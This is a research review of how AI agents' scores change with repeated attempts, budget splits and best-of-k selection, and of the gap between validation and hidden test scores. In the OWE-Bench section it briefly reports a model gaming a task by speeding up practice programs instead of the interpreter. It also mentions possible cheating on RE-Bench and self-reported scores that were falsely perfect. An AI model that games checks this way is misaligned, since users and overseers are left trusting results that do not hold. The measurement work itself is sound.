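The leaderboard reports average medal rates, not pass@k. Most evaluations would also be too small for a reliable pass@k curve. Brilliantov and colleagues observe that, because of the cost, published results rarely use more than three runs per competition. Under the 2024 rule, pass@k is reported only up to half the number of runs, so three runs allow only pass@1.

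Brilliantov's team measured how much repeated attempts helped GLM 5.2. Each attempt was a separate session of at most six hours, and on 29 competitions an attempt won a medal 36.8% of the time. The team then combined independent attempts totaling 24 hours, enough for at least four, and submitted the one with the best validation score. This raised the medal rate to about 47.5%. That figure is calculated from the medal rate for one continuous 24-hour session, which was 59.4%, or 11.9 points higher than for the repeated attempts.

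The increase of about 11 points is smaller than o1-preview's 17, but GLM 5.2 chose its attempt by validation score, as a user would have to, while o1-preview's figure assumes an oracle that always picks the best attempt. GLM 5.2's average percentile was 55.2 for a single attempt and 64.2 for the attempt with the best validation score. It would have been 71.0 if the team had always known which attempt was best, so self-selection captured a little over half of the possible gain.

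Further attempts added less. The self-selected percentile was 62.6 after 12 hours of attempts, and another 12 hours added 1.6 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they ran eight copies of their agent in parallel. Each copy started from scratch after every solution, and the final submission was chosen by its score on data hidden from the agents. The medal rate was 35.3% after three hours, 45.9% after 24 and 47.1% after 72. Tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours added only 1.2 points, though the standard errors were about five points, so the true gain could be somewhat larger. When the same agents could build on each other's solutions, their medal rate reached 61.1% after 72 hours.

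### What a high medal rate leaves to gain

o1-preview doubled its medal rate with repeated attempts, but a system that already wins medals in more than half of its attempts cannot. A system at 78.9% can gain at most 21.1 points from further attempts. How much it would gain depends, as before, on how its chances vary between competitions. If an agent wins a medal in a competition with probability p, a second attempt raises its chance of at least one medal by p(1 − p). That is 25 points when p is 50%, 9 points when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

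The results of Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that a given model's chance of a medal is near 0% or near 100% in many competitions. They compared two versions of their agent that differed only in which earlier solution it improved next. The two versions had the same medal rate in 24 of the 29 competitions. So many ties would be unlikely if the model's chance of a medal were near 50% in most of them. To find competitions that would distinguish between strong agents, the team dropped those that the small model Gemma 4 could already solve and those that Kimi K3 could not, which left 14 of the 30.

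Agents have more room to raise their gold rate than their overall medal rate. In the results of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro won a medal in 72.2% of attempts after 24 hours but gold in only 41.1%. By 72 hours, the overall medal rate had risen by 4.5 percentage points and the gold rate by 11.1. These gains came from a longer search, not from separate attempts, but they show that solutions can keep improving after the medal rate has nearly levelled off. CobraAgent has the highest medal rate in the comparison but less than half as many golds as AIRA2, so it has far more room to improve on pass@k for gold medals than on pass@k for any medal.

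At these success rates, the high cost of extra attempts matters. Brilliantov's team estimated that one 24-hour session with GLM 5.2 costs about $12 in model fees and between $24 and $85 in GPU rent. Ten attempts at one competition would therefore cost roughly $360 to $970.

### Gains on a continuous score

The September 2026 flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka shows how much better the best of several attempts is on one task outside MLE-bench. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments within five hours of processor time to improve its starting program. It could check its progress on 100,000 labelled flights, and the researchers scored the final program on a million unseen flights.

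The table, calculated from 312 runs, gives the hidden test score (AUC) of the program a user would get by keeping the rule-abiding attempt with the best validation score. The starting program scored 0.7148.

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Gain in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 | – |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 | 0.0081 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 | 0.0114 |
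| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 | 0.0136 |

A typical single attempt improved the starting program by 0.0264, and taking the best of ten attempts added about half as much again. More than half of that extra gain came from the second and third attempts, and the last five together added only 0.0022. If scores followed a normal distribution with the typical spread between runs, ten attempts would have raised the median by about 0.016, so the upper tail of the scores seems somewhat shorter than a normal distribution's.

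Extra attempts helped most when a single attempt would have gone badly. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076. Few of these bad results were outright failures like those on MLE-bench in 2024. All 312 programs ran, and every one that followed the rules beat the starting program, though the weakest beat it by only 0.0007.

Unlike the gains in the 2024 pass@k figures, these were available to an ordinary user, because choosing by validation score worked almost as well as choosing by the hidden test score. The average loss was at most 0.00005. The validation set was large and came from the same year as the hidden test flights, which isn't possible for many Kaggle problems.

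Repeated attempts also improved the score about as much as using a larger model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the median program from three attempts scored 0.7473, while a single attempt with the larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.7482. Three attempts with the larger model did better than either, with a median of 0.7564. Attempts at this task can be cheap. In one comparison of coding agents using the same model, a run cost 8 cents in model fees with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code.

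The improvement was partly specific to 2006, the year of both the validation and the hidden flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the gain over the starting program remained, and the spread between runs halved. The gain from best-of-k depends on that spread, so a user who kept the best of three attempts could probably expect at most half of the 0.0081 on the next year's flights.

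## Many short attempts or one long one under a fixed budget

Comparing a single attempt with the best of ten gives the best-of-ten approach about ten times the budget. A fairer comparison fixes the total budget. At a constant hourly cost, the same budget pays for either the best of k attempts of length t or one attempt of length k × t.

A user who can pay for eight hours of an agent's time could buy one eight-hour attempt, four two-hour attempts or sixteen 30-minute attempts, and keep the best result. More attempts mean more chances of an unusually good one. But every attempt starts from nothing, so the agent has to read the task and prepare the data again, and it can't build on what it learned in earlier attempts.

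The table shows this calculation for three invented agents. The calculation uses a normal distribution of scores with a standard deviation of 0.15 at every attempt length, so the best of four attempts is expected to score 0.15 above the average and the best of sixteen 0.27 above it.

| Agent | Average after 30 min, 2 h, 8 h | One 8-hour attempt | Best of four 2-hour attempts | Best of sixteen 30-minute attempts |
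|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30, 0.43, 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Agent A keeps improving and should work without interruption. Agent C makes most of its progress in the first half hour, so it gains more from a fresh start than from extra time. In general, one eight-hour attempt beats four two-hour attempts if the extra six hours raise the average score by more than 1.03 standard deviations. Four two-hour attempts beat sixteen 30-minute attempts if the extra 90 minutes raise it by more than 0.74 standard deviations. Because the second threshold is lower, an agent like B does best with four two-hour attempts.

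The last two columns assume oracle selection, meaning that the user always picks the best attempt. If B's user got only half of the gain from selection, the attempt chosen from four would score 0.51, and the single long attempt would be a better use of the budget.

For tasks that an attempt either passes or fails, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple rule. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, compute

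−log(1 − p) / c

and choose the kind of attempt with the highest value. The rule follows from the formula for pass@k, because a budget of B dollars buys B / c attempts. For example, four $1 attempts that each succeed 30% of the time have a 76% chance of at least one success, so a single $4 attempt is better only if it succeeds more than 76% of the time. On one fairly easy problem, which the older model Claude Sonnet 4 solved in just under 30% of single tries, independent tries beat an agent that worked through a series of queries at the same total cost. The agent's cost grew faster than its number of queries.

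The same number of hours can cost different amounts of money. An agent in one long session sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so later hours tend to cost more than earlier ones. In tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, a continuous 24-hour session with GLM 5.2 cost about six times as much in model fees as AiScientist, a system that regularly starts fresh sessions, even though both read and wrote similar amounts of new text. The difference matters little on MLE-bench, where renting the GPU costs more than the model fees for either approach, but it could matter a lot on tasks that need no GPU.

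Strategies with the same budget can also differ in waiting time. Sixteen 30-minute attempts use as many machine-hours as one eight-hour attempt, but someone with sixteen machines can finish them in half an hour.

### RE-Bench against human experts

RE-Bench's developers used this kind of comparison to measure agents against people. They gave both the same total number of hours, let agents divide theirs into several attempts, and counted the best one. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) report in *OWE-Bench* that some of these agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones.

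Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a review of AI progress, reports that the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts with a total of two hours. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, recounts that the agents fell behind the experts with eight hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

The fourfold lead at two hours overstates the agents' advantage. The starting solution scores 0, so people who spend most of their two hours reading unfamiliar code will score close to zero, and a modest improvement by an agent can be several times as much. The experts' attempts lasted eight hours each, so their 32-hour result presumably also combines several attempts. If so, the experts gained more than the agents both from working longer and from having more results to choose from.

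Models have since become much better at these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab lists how often single attempts reach the average score of experts who worked for about eight hours:

| Model | Attempts that reach the experts' average |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The average expert's lead at eight hours has therefore disappeared, even if cheating accounts for some of the passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score of 1.27 is also higher than the human reference solutions' score of 1. These figures come from single attempts and a fixed pass mark, so they can't show whether experts would still lead with 32 hours. An agent that matches an expert at eight hours could still gain less than the expert from another 24.

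### Independent and connected agents in AIRA2

Two experiments from 2026 compare independent attempts with other uses of the same resources on MLE-bench. The first, by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, uses AIRA2, a system of eight agents that each have their own GPU and store their solutions in a shared pool. When an agent finishes, the program usually gives it a solution from the pool to improve, but in 15% of cases it gives the agent two solutions to combine.

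The program favours good solutions but doesn't always pick the best. It ranks the pool by score and sets each solution's chance of selection in proportion to a power of its rank. With ten solutions in the pool, the best has a 45% chance and the second best 27%. Weaker solutions sometimes contain a useful part. On a task predicting molecular properties, AIRA2 moved from a bronze medal to silver and later gold after borrowing a data preparation method from a much weaker solution.

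With the pool switched off, the agents work independently. The team calls this setup best-of-K, where K is the number of solutions the agents finish in the available time. The table compares the setups with and without the pool to a single agent that builds on its own earlier solutions, and lists the total GPU time for each.

| Setup | Hours | GPU-hours | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, building on its own solutions | 24 | 24 | 56.8 |
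| Eight agents, independent | 3 | 24 | 54.7 |
| Eight agents, shared pool | 3 | 24 | 59.9 |
| One agent, building on its own solutions | 72 | 72 | 63.5 |
| Eight agents, independent | 24 | 192 | 64.0 |
| Eight agents, shared pool | 24 | 192 | 71.8 |
| Eight agents, independent | 72 | 576 | 65.2 |
| Eight agents, shared pool | 72 | 576 | 76.0 |

How the agents were organised made little difference with 24 GPU-hours. The three scores are within about five points of each other, and each has a standard error of nearly four. The independent agents' percentile, like their medal rate, hardly rose beyond 24 hours, while the agents with a shared pool gained another 4.2 points. The independent agents used 192 GPU-hours in their first 24 hours to reach roughly the score that a single agent reached with 72.

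These results don't mean that one agent is always better than several. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results with one, two, four and eight agents that share a pool. For a budget of C GPU-hours, it puts the best number of agents at

N = √(γC / β)

where γ describes how quickly scores rise with time and β how quickly they rise with the number of agents. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, γ is 2.631 and β is 4.854. A budget of 24 GPU-hours should then go to four agents for six hours each, and a budget of 192 to ten agents for about 19 hours each. Doubling the budget calls for about 1.4 times as many agents, each working 1.4 times as long. The formula applies only to agents that can use each other's solutions, and the team warns against extending it to other systems.

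### Five ways to spend 24 hours

Brilliantov's team, at EPFL in Switzerland and Apple, compared five ways to use 24 hours on one GPU with GLM 5.2. Four of them used separate sessions of up to six hours and differed in what a new session started from:

- Independent attempts started from nothing.
- A chain always continued from the latest solution.
- A greedy search continued from the solution with the best validation score.
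- A search rule called UCB1 also favoured high validation scores, but gave a bonus to solutions that the agent had rarely built on.

In the fifth, the agent worked in one continuous session and decided for itself what to try next. The team matched budgets by actual session time.

| Use of the 24 hours | Percentile | Medal rate compared with one session |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | – |
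| UCB1 search | 66.9 | 6.6 points lower |
| Greedy search | 66.2 | 6.6 points lower |
| Chain | 64.7 | 7.7 points lower |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 11.9 points lower |

Independent attempts came last, but only 2.71 points behind UCB1, the best of the searches. The difference isn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 1.44-point lead for independent attempts to a 6.60-point deficit. Independent agents trailed by more in AIRA2, 7.8 points after 24 hours, but that experiment used eight GPUs, so its agents had used eight times as much GPU time by then. At 24 GPU-hours, its independent agents were 2.1 points behind a single agent that built on its own work, which is close to the result here. The models and hardware differ, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, both experiments suggest that independent attempts do nearly as well as the alternatives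 on a small budget but fall further behind on a large one.

The continuous session won significantly more medals than any of the four alternatives. Its medal rate was higher than that of independent attempts in 11 competitions, lower in two and equal in 16. Its lead in percentile was significant only over the chain and the independent attempts. Judging from the logs, one reason for the lead is that the agent in a single session built one general solution and kept changing parts of it, reusing its data preparation code and trained models. Another reason is that users have trouble picking the best of several independent attempts. With perfect selection, those attempts would have nearly matched the session's percentile.

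The advantage of a long session depends on the model. With Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as with GLM 5.2, a long session did better than independent attempts on both measures. With the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, independent attempts had the better percentile by 4.0 points, although the long session still won more medals. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that a small model may be less able to organise a day's work, or may lose important details when it summarises its history to fit its limited memory.

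The team also ran three continuous sessions side by side on one machine for 24 hours, using 14 of the harder competitions. The medal rate was 52.4% with three sessions and 55.7% with one, a difference well within the margin of error. When the three sessions could send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%. The outcome may differ from AIRA2's because the agents there exchanged finished, scored solutions instead of messages.

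### A randomised test of splitting

Cole and colleagues simply divided one attempt into two, which neither of the earlier experiments did. In a randomised test on five engineering tasks from OWE-Bench, they ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either once with the full time limit of four or eight hours, or twice with half the limit each. When they ran a model twice, they kept the run that scored better on example cases the agent could see. The official score came from hidden cases. They repeated this comparison 48 times for each model on each task, for 1,440 runs in total.

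Scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The second and fourth score columns are calculated from published differences, so their last digits may be slightly off.

| Task | One full-length run | One half-length run | Better of two, by visible score | Better of two, by hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model to handle longer texts | 0.533 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 0.413 |
| Design concrete buildings | 0.438 | 0.340 | 0.368 | 0.387 |
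| Design an electric aircraft | 0.630 | 0.521 | 0.568 | 0.590 |
| Fill gaps in satellite images | 0.360 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Arrange a program's code in memory | 0.644 | 0.589 | 0.643 | 0.678 |
| Average | 0.521 | 0.430 | 0.468 | 0.489 |

On average, halving the time lowered the score by 0.091, and choosing between two half-length runs recovered 0.037 of that. The full-length run scored 0.053 higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.039 to 0.067. Even an oracle that always picked the better half-length run would have scored lower than the full-length run on average. It would have scored higher on the satellite and memory tasks, where halving the time lowered the score least relative to the difference between runs.

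Claude Opus 5.5 worked differently when it had less time, so its shorter runs were not equivalent to long runs cut short. It always finished before its limit, even when the limit was halved. On the aircraft task, every run was allowed twelve test flights. Opus typically used the last one after 79 minutes when it had eight hours and after 51 minutes when it had four, and it stopped soon afterwards. Although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs were over within four hours, they scored 0.111 higher on average than the runs with a four-hour limit. GLM-5.3, however, worked for about 1.6 hours on the same task and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen. Evaluators comparing short and long attempts therefore have to run both, because a snapshot of a long attempt may not show what the agent would have done with less time.

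Extending a long attempt eventually adds too little to justify the extra time. On the building and memory tasks, scores rose by about 9 points out of 100 in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last quarter. The team gave some finished runs on these tasks another hour, which added half a point.

The advantage of full-length runs may also be smaller on other tasks. Across all 26 tasks in the benchmark, extending runs from half the time limit to the full limit raised Opus's score by 10.0 points but Sol's by only 4.0. Choosing between two half-length runs added about 4 points in the randomised test, so for Sol the two approaches might score nearly the same on the whole benchmark.

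### How long an attempt needs to be

Repeating short attempts doesn't help if each one ends before the agent has anything working. *SEAR* (2026) shows this with agents that write programs to control robots. It compared one 60-minute session with best-of-3, which takes the attempt with the best validation score out of three 20-minute attempts. Of the five models tested, only GPT-5.6 Sol typically reached its first success within 20 minutes, and it scored just 2.9 points higher with the long session than with best-of-3. The other four models scored between 14.5 and 31.9 points higher. In two comparisons between a two-hour session and three 40-minute attempts, best-of-3 scored higher by 1.6 and 2.8 points.

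Once attempts are long enough to work, exactly how the budget is split among them often matters less. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) gave agents a total of 256 steps to improve solutions to ten engineering problems, where in each step the agent changes a solution and gets a score for it. The best configuration counts as 1.

| Separate attempts | Steps per attempt | Relative score of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
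| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

A user who ran four attempts at once would have finished in about a quarter of the time and lost 1% of the score.

Attempts can also be too long. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 52 runs in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that controls a machine. From these runs, the researchers calculated what the same total number of rewrites would have achieved if divided into runs of different lengths. Runs of 10 or 20 rewrites came close to the best possible split, while single rewrites from scratch and runs of 30 did clearly worse. Agent B in the invented example shows the same pattern.

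### The expenditure horizon

Hours are a poor unit for comparing people and agents, because an agent may use dozens of GPUs in an hour and a person may use none. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing them by cost instead, using an agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one. On RE-Bench the curves for agents and experts crossed in a similar way, but its developers didn't use the crossing point to measure the agents.

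METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what people achieve per dollar, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent roughly 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model then estimated the effort behind the other records from their code and discussion pages, and METR adjusted its estimates upwards to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1% of speed. If an agent has made training A(x) per cent faster after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

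A(x) = x / 2,500

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a training-time record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. The agents had 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. An agent could time its own versions of the program as often as it liked, and the first progress curves showed the best time so far. Training time varies slightly between executions of the same program, so a lucky measurement looks like progress and stays in the curve.

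METR therefore ran every apparent improvement at least 40 more times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make steady progress, but in the reruns their final programs were no faster than the one they started with, so their expenditure horizon is zero. The other four models made real improvements and had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which is comparable to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs".

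These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, even the ranking of the two models reverses. METR also ran each model only once, so part of the difference between them could be luck.

Even if an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it again on the improved program won't double the gain. METR's explanation is that the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and finds most of them early, so few are left to find in a second run. People progress more slowly at first but can find kinds of improvement that the agent misses, so they overtake it as the budget grows.

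## Who picks the best attempt

Running several attempts helps a user only if someone can pick out a good one. Published best-of-k scores often rely on oracle selection, which a user can't do. For example, a company that has an agent build eight models to forecast next month's sales must pick one before it has the sales figures that would show which is best.

A user without the hidden grader can use self-selection, keeping the attempt with the best validation score. The selection gap is the difference in hidden test score between that attempt and the one the hidden grader would pick. Cole and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 averages 54.6% on OWE-Bench and reaches 68.3% with the best of eight attempts, but they used the hidden grader to pick the best attempts. Measuring how much of that increase a user would get requires self-selection.

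### A simple model of the gap

Suppose the validation scores and hidden test scores of attempts at one task follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The hidden scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. An attempt whose validation score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected hidden score of

μ + ρσz

Let m be the expected highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for k = 8. The attempt with the best validation score is on average m standard deviations above the mean on that score. The expected hidden scores are therefore

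self-selection: μ + ρσm

oracle selection: μ + σm

Self-selection earns ρ times the oracle's gain, and the selection gap is (1 − ρ)σm.

If attempts average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and ρ is 0.5, the oracle's choice among eight attempts scores 0.64 and the user's scores 0.57. Perfect selection from two or three attempts would do about as well as the user's choice from eight. The user would need to choose from more than 200 attempts to reach 0.64.

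In this model, validation scores can all be far too high without affecting the choice, because adding 20 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The share of the gain a user captures also doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The OWE-Bench results fit this well. Cole and colleagues found that self-selection captured between 52% and 57% of the oracle's gain for every k from two to eight.

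The model no longer holds when a few attempts have very inaccurate validation scores. The highest score is then likely to be one of these, and extra attempts can make the choice worse.

### Measured gaps

In an early measurement on MLE-bench, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the final submission by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The candidate solutions came from one search, so bad selection can lower even a single-attempt score.

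Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap for independent attempts and for submissions within one continuous session. Cole's team took eight attempts by each of 14 models at 21 engineering tasks. They used the same formula to score every final result on the example cases the agent could see and on the hidden cases. They then compared picking an attempt at random, by visible score, and by hidden score. The table also includes the flight-delay study.

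| Choice among | Measure | Average attempt | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions from one search, MLE-bench, 2025 | Medal rate (%) | – | – | – | 9 to 13 |
| Independent attempts over 24 hours, MLE-bench | Percentile | 55.2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Submissions from one 24-hour session, MLE-bench | Percentile | – | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Eight attempts, OWE-Bench | Score out of 100 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
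| Ten attempts, flight delays | AUC | 0.7412 | 0.7548 | 0.7548 | under 0.0001 |

The gaps are in different units, but they can be compared as shares of the oracle's gain. Self-selection captured 57% of that gain with independent attempts on MLE-bench, 52% on OWE-Bench, and nearly all of it on flight delays. The medal-rate gap for the continuous session was 3.1 points (59.4% against 62.5%), well below the 2025 gaps of 9 to 13 points, though the agents and competitions differ.

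On OWE-Bench, picking by visible score beat picking at random in 215 of the 294 model-task combinations and did worse in 44. If Claude Fable 5.2 gained the average share, a user with eight attempts would get about 62%, not 68.3%.

Even that estimate may be slightly too high, because Cole's team computed the visible scores themselves, and on some tasks, such as aircraft design, the agent can't compute its own score. So they also asked each model to read the log of each of its runs and predict the hidden score. Picking the attempt with the best prediction captured 41% of the oracle's gain, compared with 50% for picking by visible score on the same attempts.

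However, part of the oracle's lead is luck, because an attempt can happen to suit the particular hidden cases. Cole and colleagues tested this on 16 new buildings in a task to design cheaper concrete frames. Designs from the attempts picked by visible score beat those from the oracle's original picks by 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least on this task, a user therefore loses less in real use than the selection gap suggests.

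### Small validation sets and different splits

A validation score is a measurement on a limited sample. If the true quality of attempts varies with standard deviation s, and the validation score adds an independent error with standard deviation e, the correlation between the score and true quality is

ρ = s / √(s² + e²)

A larger validation set reduces the error in validation scores (e). A validation set of a given size is less useful for choosing among attempts of similar quality (small s) than among attempts that differ widely.

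This formula explains the flight-delay result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate a scoring error of 0.00049 AUC on their million hidden flights. The error on the 100,000 validation flights should be about √10 times as large, or 0.0015. Attempts typically varied by 0.0107, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.99, the same as the rank correlation they found between validation and hidden scores.

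Few Kaggle competitions offer that much data. A melanoma validation set might have 4,100 images, about seventy of them malignant. At an AUC of 0.94, the formula Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use gives a scoring error of about 0.02. If the attempts' true AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.01, their correlation with the validation scores would be 0.45, and the user would get less than half of the possible gain.

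That calculation assumes each attempt uses its own validation images. If all attempts use the same images, an unusually hard image lowers every score, and much of the error cancels when the user compares the scores. With different images, an attempt can score highest because its images were easy. Agents that start from scratch usually design their own validation, so one may use five-fold cross-validation while another sets aside a tenth of the data.

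Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this is why independent attempts had the largest gap of the five strategies they tested:

| Use of the 24 hours | Gap in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 6.8 |
| UCB1 search | 4.0 |
| Greedy search | 2.8 |
| Chain | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 1.9 |

An agent in a continuous session can reuse the same validation code throughout, so its scores are comparable. The sessions in a chain can also keep the same validation method. But the chain's small gap could also be explained by its solutions resembling each other, which shrinks the gap. The chain had the lowest oracle percentile of the five, 66.9, which fits that explanation. The explanation fits the continuous session less well, because that session had the highest oracle percentile.

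The same team also tested three sessions running side by side. Letting the sessions exchange messages lowered the medal rate by 19.1 percentage points with self-selection, but by only 7.7 points with oracle selection, from 60.7% to 53.0%. Most of the loss under self-selection therefore came from choosing the wrong submission.

### Visible cases that miss hidden failures

A large, shared validation set still misleads if it tests the wrong things. The share of the oracle's gain that self-selection captured on OWE-Bench ranged from nothing to all of it, depending on the task:

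| Task | Random attempt | Best visible score | Best hidden score | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a GPU kernel for language models | 34.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 100% |
| Train a language model to solve chess puzzles | 25.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 99% |
| Design an electric aircraft | 29.1 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 83% |
| Speed up a Python interpreter | 21.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 19% |
| Fill gaps in satellite images | 23.9 | 24.8 | 34.0 | 9% |
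| Shorten a script that replays database changes | 19.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 | 7% |
| Detect bearing faults on unfamiliar machines | 33.1 | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0% |

On the kernel and chess tasks, the visible and hidden cases are alike, and the score measures speed or accuracy in fine steps. On the bearing task, agents have data from some machines, and the hidden cases come from other machines. Every attempt at this task got a perfect visible score, so picking by that score was no better than picking at random.

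On software tasks, a faster program scores zero if it gives a wrong answer, and the visible cases may not trigger the error. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. On the interpreter task, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter. Across the eight software tasks, self-selection captured 34% of the oracle's gain, compared with 71% across the five machine learning tasks.

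Inflated visible scores did no harm where they kept attempts in roughly the right order, as the simple model predicts. On the aircraft task, visible scores were 13 points too high on average, but picking by them still captured 83% of the gain. Across all 21 tasks, however, self-selection tended to capture less of the gain where visible scores overstated hidden scores more (rank correlation −0.81). Cases that miss a serious failure inflate the score and also hide which attempts have that failure.

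### Bugs in self-reported scores

Many agents write the code that computes their own validation score, and that code can be wrong. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a Kaggle competition where competitors had to predict whether a person would prefer the first chatbot's answer, prefer the second's, or call it a tie. The competition used log loss, an error measure that is lower for better predictions and zero for perfect ones.

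The agent's code stored the true outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 for any predictions. The search program then treated an unremarkable solution as its best.

A solution with this bug gets a perfect score, which no valid solution can beat, so it stays ranked first for the rest of the search. Longer searches are also more likely to produce such a bug. If one candidate in a hundred had one, the chance of at least one would be 45% in a search with 60 candidates and 87% in a search with 200.

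The search program can also misread a correct score. MLEvolve, for example, uses a language model to find the validation score in the text each candidate program prints. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that such systems often miss a score or extract the wrong number.

### How AIRA2 evaluates its solutions

AIRA2, the system of eight agents with a shared pool of solutions, takes scoring out of the agents' hands. Its developers call the procedure Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

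1. Before the search begins, the team randomly splits the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for the final choice. Every agent and every repetition of the experiment uses the same split.
2. Agents receive the labels for the training data only.
3. When an agent submits a solution, the controlling program runs it in a separate computing environment and scores it on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
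4. The program uses these search scores to decide which solutions the agents should build on.
5. When time runs out, the program submits the solution with the best score on the data for the final choice. Until then, neither the agents nor the search have used that data.

The fixed split makes scores comparable across solutions, and separate scoring prevents an agent's bug from producing a false result. Hiding the labels also stops agents from training on the data used to judge them. AIRA2 doesn't retrain the chosen solution on the parts it held back, so a fifth of the labelled data is never used to train it.

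To measure the effect, the team ran AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 Pro again, but let agents split the data and report scores in their own way:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile with the procedure | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Gold medals with the procedure | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold medals without it | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

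The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly smaller than those in its results table. Each percentile has a standard error of about four points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that the procedure helps considerably.

Most of the benefit had appeared by three hours, so the procedure does more than prevent problems late in a long search. At 24 hours, it raised the average percentile by 15 points but the gold rate by only 1.5. One likely reason is that it mainly prevents very bad choices, such as submitting a worthless solution with a false perfect score, and helps less when the search is already going well.

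The procedure does not always pick the best attempt. Choosing by hidden test score instead would have added about four percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours.

### Noise or memorisation

Earlier work found that an agent's hidden test results could get worse during a long search while its validation scores kept improving. Researchers attributed this to overfitting, where a search keeps solutions that suit the validation examples but not the problem in general. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, such as lucky splits and false scores, caused the decline instead.

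One test for overfitting compared two ways of choosing AIRA2's final solution, by its score on the search data and by its score on data the search had not used. If the search had overfitted, solutions chosen the first way should have done worse on the hidden test as time went on, and the second way should have given clearly better ones. Instead, hidden test results kept improving with the first method, and the second method's results were only marginally different.

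This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit its search data within 72 hours, but weaker evidence about earlier systems, whose agents could see the validation labels and might have tuned their solutions to them. AIRA2 both fixes the split and hides the labels, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. When the team tried to reproduce the decline by removing the procedure, the percentile fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

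### Other attempts to narrow the gap

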